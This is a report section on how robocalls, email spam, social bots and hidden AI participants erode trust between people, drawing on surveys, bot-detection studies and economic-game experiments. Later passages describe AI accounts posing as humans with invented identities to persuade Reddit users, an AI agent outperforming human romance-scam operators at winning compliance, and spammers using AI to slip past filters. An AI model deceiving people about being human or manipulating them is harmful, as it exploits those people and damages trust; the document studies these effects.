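Most of these participants were paid volunteers or students with nothing at stake, and people with money to lose might pay closer attention. They could also check in ways the experiments didn't allow, such as calling back on a published number. But stakes alone don't make people notice a machine. The University of Gothenburg's *The influence of AI on trust in human interaction* describes a would-be scammer who listens patiently to rambling, repetitive stories from what he thinks is an elderly man but is actually a computer playing recorded loops.

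The encounters were also short, and none continued over days or weeks. A longer single conversation doesn't seem to help much. Hager and colleagues found that people's accuracy stayed close to chance at most conversation lengths, though few of the conversations they studied were very long.

The evidence on whether experience helps people spot AI is weaker than it looks. Yan and colleagues found no link between knowing more about AI and spotting it, but each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to measure one person's ability. Jones and Bergen also found no consistent effect of age, knowledge of language models or chatbot use. The students in their study did slightly better than the online workers, possibly because, as UC San Diego suggests, they could ask one another about life on campus. A groomer could also ask a caller about something local, although an AI agent might know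 the answer.

It is still unclear whether training would help. Everyday practice may teach people little, because someone who hangs up on a suspected machine rarely finds out whether it was one.

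## What did robocalls and spam do to the telephone and to email?

People who can't tell a machine from a person in conversation can still avoid talking to anyone they don't know, and most Americans now do this on the phone. Automated messages flooded both the telephone and email long before AI could hold a conversation, yet email has stayed usable. The two histories are rough natural experiments. Conditions changed without any researcher arranging it, but there is no similar country without robocalls to compare against, and people's habits were changing for other reasons too.

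### How many robocalls people get

Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or roughly 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, extrapolated this figure from the calls its users get. The count includes lawful calls, such as school closure notices and airline flight updates. In *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February*, YouMail classes 27 per cent of the calls in February 2026 as notifications, 15 per cent as payment reminders and 58 per cent as telemarketing or scams.

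At that rate, the average American gets seven or eight sales and scam robocalls a month. The true figure may be lower, since people who get many such calls have the most reason to install the app. But the count excludes calls that salespeople dial by hand.

Even two sales and scam calls a week can make unknown numbers not worth answering, because wanted calls from those numbers are rare too. Friends and relatives are usually in the phone's contacts, and a recorded reminder is almost as useful as a voicemail. Suppose that someone gets one live call a month from an unknown number that is worth answering, and 7.5 sales and scam calls. Then *p*, the share of calls worth answering, is 1/8.5, or about 0.12. That is below the threshold, which is 0.2 if answering a wanted call does four times as much good as answering an unwanted one does harm.

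Robocalls increased quickly in the late 2010s. Hiya, a company that monitors spam calls, counted 18 billion in the United States in 2017 and 26.3 billion in 2018, according to Shenandoah Country Q102's *Most People Don't Answer the Phone Anymore, Thanks to Robocalls* (2019). YouMail's more recent totals show little growth, though they can't be compared directly with Hiya's because the two companies count differently. SecureWorld's *52.5B Robocalls in 2025* gives YouMail's totals as 52.8 billion for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025, and between 50 and 55 billion in each of the past five years.

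The mix of robocalls has changed more than the total number. Telecompetitor, citing YouMail's data, reported that scam robocalls fell by 22 per cent in 2024 while telemarketing calls rose by almost 26 per cent. Call volume often falls after the authorities stop a major scam or phone companies introduce a new defence, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it tends to recover once callers find a workaround, such as using new numbers.

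Complaints have fallen much further. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, received about five million reports of unwanted calls in the 2021 financial year and about 48 per cent fewer in 2025. Fewer scam calls and better blocking probably explain some of that fall, but people may also be complaining less because they no longer pick up. Falling complaints are therefore weak evidence that the phone has become more trustworthy.

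### Who still answers

In July 2020, only 19 per cent of American adults said they generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Another 67 per cent said they let such calls ring but checked for a voicemail, and the remaining 14 per cent said they generally ignored the voicemail as well. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020), which is based on a survey of 10,211 people.

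Unknown callers could therefore still reach most people, but only by leaving a voicemail, which usually gives a name and a reason, and waiting for them to decide whether to respond. This saves people time on most bad calls but delays every good one. It works poorly for a caller who needs an answer at once, such as a groomer with a cancelled appointment to fill that afternoon.

Newer surveys mostly come from companies that sell protection against unwanted calls, and they ask a slightly different question. MediaPost's *Spam, Scam Jitters* reports that Truecaller, which makes an app that identifies callers, found in 2026 that 82 per cent of people had ignored important calls or texts for fear of fraud, up from 59 per cent in 2024. That figure can't be compared with Pew's 19 per cent, because it would include someone who answers every call but has ignored one important text. Truecaller also has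 a commercial interest in people worrying about fraud. The rise over two years is still large, if Truecaller asked similar people the same question both times.

Figures from China suggest that people there answer somewhat more often. 紫牛新闻's *AI“盲打”推销电话惹人烦！* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that phone users across the country missed 68 per cent of calls from unknown numbers on an average day in 2025, and that people aged 25 to 40 missed 76 per cent. The report covers a July 2026 complaint by Shanghai's consumer council about AI systems that call people indiscriminately to sell insurance, loans and dental implants.

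Chinese newspapers repeated these percentages widely in October, often as the council's own findings. But the July report attributes them only to survey data quoted in the media, without stating who did the survey, how many people took part or what counted as a missed call. A call may go unanswered because the recipient refused it, because blocking software stopped it or because the phone was in another room. The 68 per cent figure is therefore a rough indication at best. In an undated YouGov survey, 31 per cent of consumers in China said they often answered unknown numbers, compared with 13 per cent in the United States.

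*群众为啥不接陌生电话，三大运营商别装糊涂* (虎嗅网, 2026), an essay on why people in China no longer answer calls from strangers, reports that its author took 76 calls in a month. Thirteen came from couriers or food-delivery riders, and the rest of the unknown callers were selling something or trying to defraud him, so his *p* was about 0.17. He writes that he is reluctant to answer but afraid of missing something important, as one would expect of someone so close to his threshold.

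### How much was due to robocalls?

Mobile phones also gave people new ways to avoid calls. They display the caller's number, so people can spot ones they don't recognise, and they let people text instead, which doesn't require immediate attention. Pew's researchers suggested, without claiming to know, that people had stopped answering because some were tired of robocalls, some used blocking software and some screened calls because of their work or daily routine.

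A preference for texting seems unlikely to be the main cause of unanswered calls, because young people would then answer least. In Pew's survey, Americans aged 18 to 29 were more likely than older people to take calls from unknown numbers. Across YouGov's markets, 22 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 often answered, compared with 15 per cent of those over 55. The Chinese figures suggest the opposite, but they don't include a number for older people. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 poll of 1,133 American adults, about seven in ten people aged 60 or over said they received a suspected scam by some channel every day, compared with about four in ten under 30. Older people may answer less because more of the calls and messages they receive are scams.

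Suspicion of scams doesn't fully explain who answers calls from unknown numbers. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to answer than White adults, according to Pew Research Center, even though more of them said that people often pretend to be someone else to steal personal information (63 per cent of Black adults and 56 per cent of Hispanic adults, compared with 45 per cent of White adults). The same pattern held for people on low incomes. This fits the answering rule if people in these groups are more often expecting a call from an employer, a clinic or a benefits office, and so have more to lose by not picking up. Pew did not ask about that, so this explanation is a guess.

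Telephone polls provide a longer record. Kennedy and Hartig (2019), in *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline*, reported that 36 per cent of the people Pew tried to interview by phone took part in 1997. The rate had dropped to 9 per cent by 2012, stayed there until 2016, then fell to 7 per cent in 2017 and 6 per cent in 2018.

Most of that decline came before the surge in robocalls that Hiya measured, so the surge can't have caused it. Earlier telemarketing, caller ID and the move to mobile phones are likelier explanations. The surge is a better explanation for the later drop, which came after several stable years, as robocalls multiplied. The later drop was smaller, but it meant losing a third of the people who still took part. For each interview, a pollster needed fewer than three people on the list in 1997 and about 17 in 2018. Pew ran its 2020 survey about unanswered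 phone calls on the web, with a panel recruited from a random sample of home addresses.

### Honest callers who couldn't get through

The 2020 survey was part of Pew's research on contact tracing, in which health officials ring people who may have caught COVID-19 and ask them to stay at home. Some officials struggled to reach them. Respondents who ignored both calls and voicemails were also less likely to say they would be comfortable talking to an official or would quarantine if told they had the virus. Robocalls can't have caused all of that reluctance, since people who avoid officials for other reasons may ignore their messages too. But tracers had to find people within days, and this was harder because four in five people didn't answer calls from unknown numbers.

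Hospitals and clinics face the same problem in ordinary times. A survey of 1,000 Americans by Cloaked, which sells privacy tools, found that two-thirds had missed an important call because they ignored an unknown number, and that one in three had missed a call from a doctor, hospital or other healthcare provider, Information Security Buzz reported. Others had missed calls from employers, pharmacies and banks, or calls about family emergencies. The figures don't show how many patients called back soon afterward.

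Customers may mistake a bank's fraud alert for fraud, as they do its emails. The National Consumer Law Center's *Scam Robocalls* (2022) counts such alerts among the robocalls that people want, and puts alerts and reminders at 26 per cent of robocalls in 2021. When a customer ignores an alert, the bank may have to risk either blocking a card that its owner is using or letting a thief carry on. Customers who hang up and ring the number on the back of their card avoid the danger with little effort, but the bank then has to staff a second call.

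Couriers, drivers and repair workers in China often call customers through temporary virtual numbers, so that neither side can keep the other's real number. The Shanghai consumer council therefore advised against blocking every unknown number, 紫牛新闻 reported. Because the numbers are temporary, customers can't learn to recognise them, even after many good deliveries from the same courier.

In the Chinese newspaper opinion piece *“不接陌生电话”上热搜，电话咋就成了鸡肋*, 王 (2026) argues that refusing unknown calls is rational self-protection and barely affects daily life, because couriers and hospitals can also send a text, and someone with an urgent reason will ring several times. This is a fair point about people who are easy to reach in other ways, but it applies less well to a patient who doesn't read texts, or to a small business whose customers find it by ringing around.

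### How little spam earned

Cheap automated messages reached email before the telephone, and researchers know unusually well how much money those emails made. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's operators passed instructions through relay machines, some of which the researchers controlled. The researchers rewrote the links in the spam that passed through their machines, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy, then showed an error before they could pay.

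Over 26 days, the altered pharmacy campaign sent almost 350 million emails. Receiving mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, though filters could still put those in a junk folder. About 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails sent. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

The campaign brought in about $8 for every million emails. Kanich and colleagues cited a market price of around $80 per million for having someone else send spam, and at that price the campaign would have lost money. Spamming made sense only for people who could send almost for free, such as those running the network. The researchers controlled only a small part of Storm and estimated that the whole pharmacy operation might bring in about $3.5 million a year. This was one network selling one kind of product, so other spam may have earned more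 or less.

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, mainly in filtering equipment and in time spent on messages that got through. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Each dollar they took in therefore cost other people about $100, a worse ratio than Rao and Reiley calculated for car theft.

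This is an extreme case of the externality that keeps companies calling after the thirteenth call has spoiled the phone for everyone. A spammer who had to pay even a hundredth of the damage would have had nothing left. The ratio is conservative in one respect, because it compares worldwide revenue with costs in the United States alone. But much of the estimate depends on how one values the few seconds it takes to delete an email, and those seconds may matter less to people than their hourly wage implies.

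### Why email survived

By these figures, email should have fared worse than the phone. It remained usable largely because of filters, which sort messages before anyone sees them. A mail provider can examine the text, the links and the sender's past behaviour, and compare a message with millions of others that arrived the same morning. These checks can delay a message by a few seconds without doing any harm. Users who mark a message as spam help the filter recognise the next one.

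Google reported in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Nobody can measure that percentage exactly, because a provider doesn't know about all the spam it misses, but even a less accurate filter would help a great deal. Suppose 100 emails arrive and 20 are wanted, so *p* is 0.2. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the spam and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the wanted mail leaves, on average, 19.8 wanted emails and 0.8 unwanted ones, which raises *p* to 0.96 for the mail that reaches the inbox.

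Phone companies have less information for filtering than email providers do. At a July 2026 industry panel, the telecommunications lawyer John Nelson pointed out that a network can see how fast a number is placing calls but not what the caller will say, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026). The caller says nothing until someone answers, and by then the call has already interrupted them. A wrongly blocked call may also leave no trace, whereas people can check their junk folder for missing email.

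Unwanted email is also less trouble to deal with. Deleting a message takes a moment, and the reader chooses when to do it. If that moment is worth 5 cents and a wanted message is worth $4, email is worth checking as long as just over one message in a hundred is wanted. People might therefore have kept reading email even with mediocre filters. This calculation leaves out fraud, where a single mistake can cost the reader far more than 5 cents.

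Filters have not made email safe. *Daily Scams* (Gallagher, 2025), a summary of a Pew survey, reports that about one in three Americans say they get scam emails every day, and the same share say they get scam calls daily. But a person can see a scam email every day and still find nearly everything else in the inbox useful. People trust their email provider to remove most of the junk, and they may put very little trust in an unknown sender whose message gets through.

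### What filtering costs honest senders

Every filter makes mistakes, and many of them harm honest senders. A job applicant whose email lands in a junk folder may conclude that the employer wasn't interested, while the employer never learns that she applied. Neither has a reason to complain to the mail provider, so these errors are hard to count.

Filters also favour senders with an established sending history. Carlos Fenollosa, a software engineer, ran his own mail server for 23 years and gave up in 2022, complaining that the large providers blocked or hid his messages even though he followed the recommended practices. Providers have good reason to be wary of unfamiliar servers, because spammers change servers often. So individuals and small organisations pay one of the big companies to send their mail.

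Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. If three recipients in a thousand report a sender's messages as spam, that can endanger delivery to the rest. This gives a shop a reason to stop writing to people who don't want its newsletter, which is roughly what the economics of congestion implies it should do. The limit may be harder on a charity or a campaign whose messages are honest but unpopular with a few recipients.

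### Spam written by AI

Filters and readers used to recognise spam partly because the same clumsy text went to everyone, but AI lets spammers produce many fluent variations. In *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI*, the security company Barracuda (2025) analysed unwanted emails it had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Working with researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, it trained a detector on the assumption that people had written nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT came out. By April 2025, the detector classified 51 per cent of spam as AI-generated, but only 14 per cent of business email fraud, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager and asks an employee to send money.

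The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but did not convey more urgency. Barracuda suggested that attackers were using AI mainly to polish their English and to test wordings that might get past filters. The analysis covered only emails that Barracuda had caught, so the 51 per cent figure doesn't measure how many got through, and the AI-written share of those could be higher. The figure also depends on a detector's guesses about whether a person or an AI wrote each email.

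When an email's wording no longer helps, filters can still check the sender's history and the links. They have less to check when an email asks for a reply and contains no link, or when it comes from a hijacked account with years of normal use. The low figure for business fraud suggests that criminals had not yet moved most of that work to AI in early 2025. Any later growth there would be more worrying than the same growth in pharmacy spam, because a convincing message to one person matters most in business fraud.

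### Moving to texts

As people stopped answering calls, many callers turned to texts. The newspaper commentator 吕 (2026), in *让接陌生电话重新成为没什么风险的小事*, compares this to Akerlof's used-car market, because couriers, hospitals and schools that can't get through switch to texts and apps, so sales pitches and traps make up a growing share of the remaining calls.

Unwanted senders also moved to text messages. Americans received an average of 7.3 billion automated texts a month in 2021 and 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. This comparison may exaggerate the growth, because the first figure is a yearly average and the second is for one December, when shops and delivery firms may be busier. In 2025, automated texts were the most common way for impostors to contact the people they defrauded. Reported losses from impostor fraud as a whole exceeded $3.5 billion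 that year.

Robocalls stayed near 50 billion a year as spam texts rose, so the texts mostly came on top of calls. The rise therefore doesn't prove that spammers left the phone because nobody answered. Texts would have attracted them anyway, because texts are cheap and people read them. Phone companies had also begun to sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN system to vouch for the number displayed, and no equivalent existed for texts. Texts are harder to filter than email because no single company can see them all. Josh Bercu, who runs the US industry's effort to trace illegal calls, told the July panel that sometimes the phone company can see a message and sometimes the maker of the phone's operating system can.

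There is little sign so far that people have started answering again. Scam robocalls fell in 2024, but Truecaller's respondents reported ignoring important calls and texts more often in 2026 than in 2024. News about AI also gives people new reasons to be cautious. China's Ministry of State Security recently advised people to stay silent for three seconds after answering an unknown number, in case the caller wants to record and clone their voice. That silence may well lead honest callers to hang up.

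Some Chinese phone users answer an unknown number only if it calls twice in a row. 王 describes the second call as a small effort that shows the caller is sincere. It takes time from a busy nurse with other patients to ring, but almost no effort or money from an automated caller. One AI calling system in China can place 1,000 to 2,000 calls a day at about 0.12 yuan a minute, or less than two US cents. The rule stops working once telemarketers set their systems to call twice.

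## What do social bots and hidden AI participants do to trust between people?

People can count the bad calls they get because the phone rings each time. Social media users can't count the bots they encounter, because a bot can pass for a person and someone who posts constantly about politics can look like a bot. They have to guess how many of the accounts they see belong to real people, and researchers have struggled to make much better estimates.

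### How many accounts are bots?

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that between 9 and 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots. They trained software on accounts that people had labelled as bot or human, then ran it on others. The public version, Botometer, scored each account from 0 (like a human) to 1 (like a bot), using about a thousand features such as its posting times, wording and followers.

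To count bots from scores, researchers have to choose a cut-off and call every account that scores above it a bot. Pew Research Center used 0.43 in one study, while a study of German political parties used 0.76. A lower cut-off catches more bots but also mislabels more humans. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) repeated its analysis at every cut-off from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, but many studies report only one.

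Researchers also count different things. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, list some of the best-known results. Automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets that linked to popular websites, bots wrote 19 per cent of tweets about the 2016 US election, and bots made up 9.9 per cent of the followers of German parties. All three figures could be right, because a few bots can post far more than many people do. Trends also depend on whether researchers sample accounts or posts. *X under Musk’s leadership* sampled accounts at random and found that bot scores rose after Elon Musk bought Twitter. When it sampled posts and scored the accounts behind them, it found no significant rise, but with only 100 accounts or posts from each period, it could easily have missed a modest change.

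### Humans counted as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, most of them easy to identify as human or bot, such as those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament and self-declared bots. They collected scores daily for three months in 2019, then simulated a Twitter on which 15 per cent of accounts were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, Botometer missed about 80 per cent of the bots, and 41 per cent of the accounts it flagged as bots were human.

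Botometer could do this badly while mislabelling few humans. Out of 1,000 accounts, 150 would be bots. Botometer would flag 30 of them, along with about 21 of the 850 humans (2.5 per cent). A researcher who counted the flagged accounts would report that 5 per cent of accounts were bots, a third of the true share. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, Botometer would flag 10 of them and about 24 humans, so about seven in ten flagged accounts would be human.

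Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how common they are. Let *s* be the true share of bots, *r* the share of bots that the software catches, and *f* the share of humans that it flags by mistake. The share of all accounts that it flags is *q* = *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*), so *s* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). In the example, that is (0.051 − 0.025)/(0.2 − 0.025), or about 0.15, the true share. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a correction of this kind to estimate that about one in four web pages had AI-generated text by August 2026. Without the correction, the study's detector found far too much AI text on pages from before ChatGPT, when there was very little.

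The corrected figure depends on the error rates used to calculate it. If *f* were 4 per cent instead of 2.5, the same count of flagged accounts would mean that about 7 per cent were bots, not 15. Error rates also vary. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used German politicians as the humans, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human. Scores changed over the three months too, and 27 per cent of the self-described bots were above the cut-off at some times and below it at others. Botometer's creators replied that some of the politicians might have automated their accounts. The two researchers checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found one who had, by forwarding her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had not been tweeting. A newer version of Botometer did better overall, though Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought several of the problems remained.

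A French study of fake news on Twitter, *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), checked by hand all 272 accounts in its sample with a bot-detection score above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. That suggests a very high error rate, but the checkers may have missed some bots, since people are poor at telling machines from humans in conversation. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recounts that earlier detection software also did much worse on bots designed to look human. Estimates of bot numbers can therefore include real people, such as quiet politicians, and miss the human-looking bots that matter most for trust.

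Researchers also have fewer ways to measure bots than they used to. Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023, and Botometer now provides only past scores. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified, but most were helpful programs that moderated forums or answered commands, and few pretended to be people. Sun and colleagues expect that they undercounted covert bots, which may delete their accounts before enough users have voted on them. Other researchers look for AI-written text instead. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 per cent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments rose no faster in forums where people ask for information than in other forums,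 which doesn't rule out a rise in both. Neither result shows how many bots there are, because people may use AI to write posts and bots may copy posts that people wrote.

### Whom people suspect

Trust depends on how many bots people think there are, as well as on the true number. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) uses Botometer's records of more than a million checks that members of the public made on about 835,000 Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Only 16.5 per cent of those accounts had a bot score of 0.8 or more, while 31.5 per cent scored 0.2 or less. Botometer's errors make it impossible to say how many were bots, but most of the accounts people suspected probably belonged to humans.

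Suspicion was more accurate when several people shared it, but most of the accounts they checked still did not score as bots. Among accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, 28.3 per cent had a bot score of 0.8 or more. By August 2026, X, formerly Twitter, had suspended 22.3 per cent of these accounts, compared with an estimated 12.9 per cent of checked accounts in general.

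The accounts people checked with Botometer, a bot-detection tool, had more followers than average, and more of them posted about politics, cryptocurrency or something for sale. People did not mainly check accounts that fit the popular image of a bot. New accounts were less common among those checked than on Twitter generally, and names ending in a long string of digits were hardly more common. People rarely checked K-pop fans, who post a great deal and often repeat themselves. Elmas suggests that suspicion may depend more on what an account advocates than on how automated it looks. Botometer's users may also just have seen more politics than K-pop, since most of the accounts they checked tweeted in English.

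Accounts that mostly wrote replies usually scored lower when a crowd checked them, so the crowd may often have been checking humans who liked to argue. Elmas cites earlier research finding that people increasingly call others bots to discredit them in political arguments. Other people's bots give an opponent an easy reason to ignore a post that a human wrote. The effect on the writer is similar to that on a receptionist whom a patient mistakes for a robocall.

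News can prompt suspicion as well. The largest burst of Botometer checks on one account came on 5 August 2022, when 217 people checked Elon Musk's account. His lawsuit over the number of bots on Twitter dominated the news that week. But interest in bots and the number of checks didn't reliably rise and fall together from month to month, so news coverage explains only part of the pattern.

Detection software can also cast false suspicion on some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old but freely available AI-text detector on almost 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of posts by others. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written.

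### Generous bots in disguise

In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested how hidden bots affect people's judgement of one another, which measuring suspicion doesn't reveal. Participants played a game for money. In each round, a player called the selector received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could keep the points or give them to one candidate, in which case they tripled to 30 and the candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question, such as how much they would give back. Players stayed anonymous and met new partners each round, so nobody could build a reputation and players could learn only what candidates were like in general.

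In the first experiment, 15 groups each had five human selectors and ten human candidates. In another 15 groups, the language model GPT-4o played five of the ten candidates, and nobody told the humans. The bots were much better partners, returning 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. They also wrote messages about two and a half times as long.

Selectors did not take advantage of this. When they invested, they chose a human 53 per cent of the time. They made the most profitable choice in 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent in the all-human groups. Always picking the candidate with the longer reply would have selected the best candidate about 76 per cent of the time, according to a longer report of the experiments, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025).

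The selectors learned about bots and humans as a single group. They expected 13.7 points from the bots, far fewer than they got, and 12.8 from the humans, slightly more than they got. Their expectations of humans were about right in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans and got 9.7. They seem to have attributed the bots' generosity to humans and the humans' lack of generosity to bots.

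Worse choices didn't necessarily make selectors poorer, because the hidden bots gave people more to gain from trust. A rough calculation from the average returns, ignoring any skill at picking partners, gives selectors about 14 points a round in the mixed groups and 12 in the all-human ones. With AI callers and sellers, the worry is that hidden agents will behave worse than the humans around them. The same confusion would then presumably lead people to expect too little of honest strangers. The experiment shows how a bad reputation could spread from machines to people, but not how far it would, because Jiang and colleagues did not test selfish bots.

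### What labels changed

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues told 300 new players that some candidates might be bots. In half of the groups, an icon also showed which candidates were bots. Without the icons, selectors again split their investments evenly between humans and bots. With the icons, selectors favoured humans at first, choosing them in 59 per cent of investments in the first two rounds, but that share fell to 42 per cent over the last five. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, so they had learned that bots were more generous.

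Selectors who saw labels earned 2.7 points a round less than the maximum possible, compared with 3.9 less for those who didn't. The labels made them less pessimistic about bots, but they still expected too much from humans. Labels could help because, at the end of each round, players saw what every candidate would have returned. People who hang up on AI callers get no such feedback, so they would have less chance to get over an initial dislike.

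A third experiment ran for 18 rounds instead of 10. Jiang and colleagues found that selectors without labels increasingly kept their points, and that those with the least accurate expectations were more likely to do so. This is the closest the experiments come to showing a general loss of trust, but the loss was limited, since those selectors still invested in about nine out of ten rounds in the second half of the game.

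### When a partner may be using AI

A hidden AI often acts for a real person who gains or loses by what it does. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied this situation with 2,905 people playing five standard economics games. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a human player, who kept the winnings. Some participants made separate decisions for when their partner chose and when ChatGPT chose. Others made one decision without knowing whether their partner had handed the choice to ChatGPT.

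People who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less trusting and less cooperative:

| Behaviour towards the partner | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Some of this caution was sensible, because ChatGPT tended to return little in the trust game. But in the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, ChatGPT always cooperated, so people who failed to cooperate earned less than they could have. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret, because a player can earn more by betraying a partner who is sure to cooperate. Low cooperation there may mean that people cared less about a machine's move than a person's, not that they distrusted it.

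When people didn't know who was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards humans, even though they expected others to delegate to AI often. Players who could delegate secretly did so for 41 per cent of their decisions. If people had weighted their trust in humans and in AI by that percentage, the share who trusted their partner would have fallen to about 69 per cent. Players therefore had a reason to hide their use of AI, and they delegated slightly more often when they could do it secretly.

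An older study seems to have found the opposite. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues studied Airbnb host profiles, some of which might have been written by AI, and found that people trusted hosts less if they thought AI had written the profile. They called this the "replicant effect" (recounted in Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, *Social Media Clones*, 2025). But Jakesch's participants had a text to be suspicious of, whereas Dvorak's saw only the rules of a game. Separate raters in Dvorak's study could rarely recognise ChatGPT from its decisions alone, but did better than chance in four of the five games once they could read its reasons. Knowing that AI could be involved may have little effect on trust until something in a message makes it seem likely, which fits Levine's truth-default theory.

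That may change as people get used to the idea. Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users about AI "clones" that might, for example, comment on friends' posts in their owner's name. The interviews suggested that clones would be convenient but would make people more sceptical of one another online. These were reactions to imagined products, and Dvorak's participants show that people can expect others to use AI without acting on that expectation. Dvorak's games also used an early version of ChatGPT and gave players no feedback between rounds, so nobody could learn from a bad experience.

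### Hidden AI in a debating forum

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts there without telling the members. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities. The researchers also had AI infer members' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts so it could tailor its arguments to them.

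Moderators and users objected to the secrecy and the false identities. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers' draft paper is no longer available.

The accounts exploited all three assumptions behind background trust. Members thought that they were arguing with people, that those people's stories were true, and that the other side wanted to discuss the question rather than test a method of persuasion. Members take the time to write careful replies partly because they believe others have done the same. A reader might value a good argument about taxes even if an AI wrote it, but a personal experience is useful as evidence only if somebody had it.

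The 34 accounts together posted only about a dozen comments a day, so many more people probably heard about the experiment than replied to one of its bots. If the experiment made members suspicious, much of the harm would have come from the news about it. But members could be angry at the researchers without distrusting other members, who were victims too. A better measure of distrust than anger would be whether members wrote fewer or shorter replies to strangers after the news broke, compared with members of similar forums that had no such experiment.

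### An AI that won more trust than people did

Romance scammers spend weeks befriending a stranger online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and winning their trust, mostly by text. Gressel and colleagues concluded that AI could do most of this work, and found that scam operations were already using it.

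They then compared an AI with human operators. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. Participants reported more trust in the AI, and 46 per cent did what it asked, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators.

With 22 people, that gap amounts to about six participants, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger, because each person rated both partners and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But the study's organisers told participants that their partners were people, whereas nobody vouches for a stranger who texts out of the blue, and targets of real scams have money to lose. The result shows that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week at least as well as these operators did, but not that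 it would take money from 46 per cent of the people it contacted.

A scam target who stops trusting affectionate strangers online may be correcting a mistake, since human scammers were deceiving people long before they had AI. But this distrust harms lonely people who are sincere and can't get a reply. AI agents could increase that harm because their labour is cheaper, so they can keep talking to people whom a human scammer would have dropped as unpromising.

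### Has trust fallen across society?

If hidden bots were wearing down trust in people generally, surveys might show it. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972, when it first asked, to 34 per cent in 2018. Much of that fall had happened by the mid-1990s, before Twitter opened in 2006, and Putnam's figures, from other surveys, put the peak in 1964. Bots can't have started the decline, though they could have slowed a recovery or added to the decline later.

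Surveys would probably miss a small effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16*t*(1 − *t*)/*d*² people, where *t* is the share who trust others and *d* is the difference to detect. With *t* at 0.34, detecting a difference of three percentage points requires about 4,000 people in each group, and detecting one point requires about 36,000. The survey question may also be the wrong one, because it is about people in general and not about strangers online.

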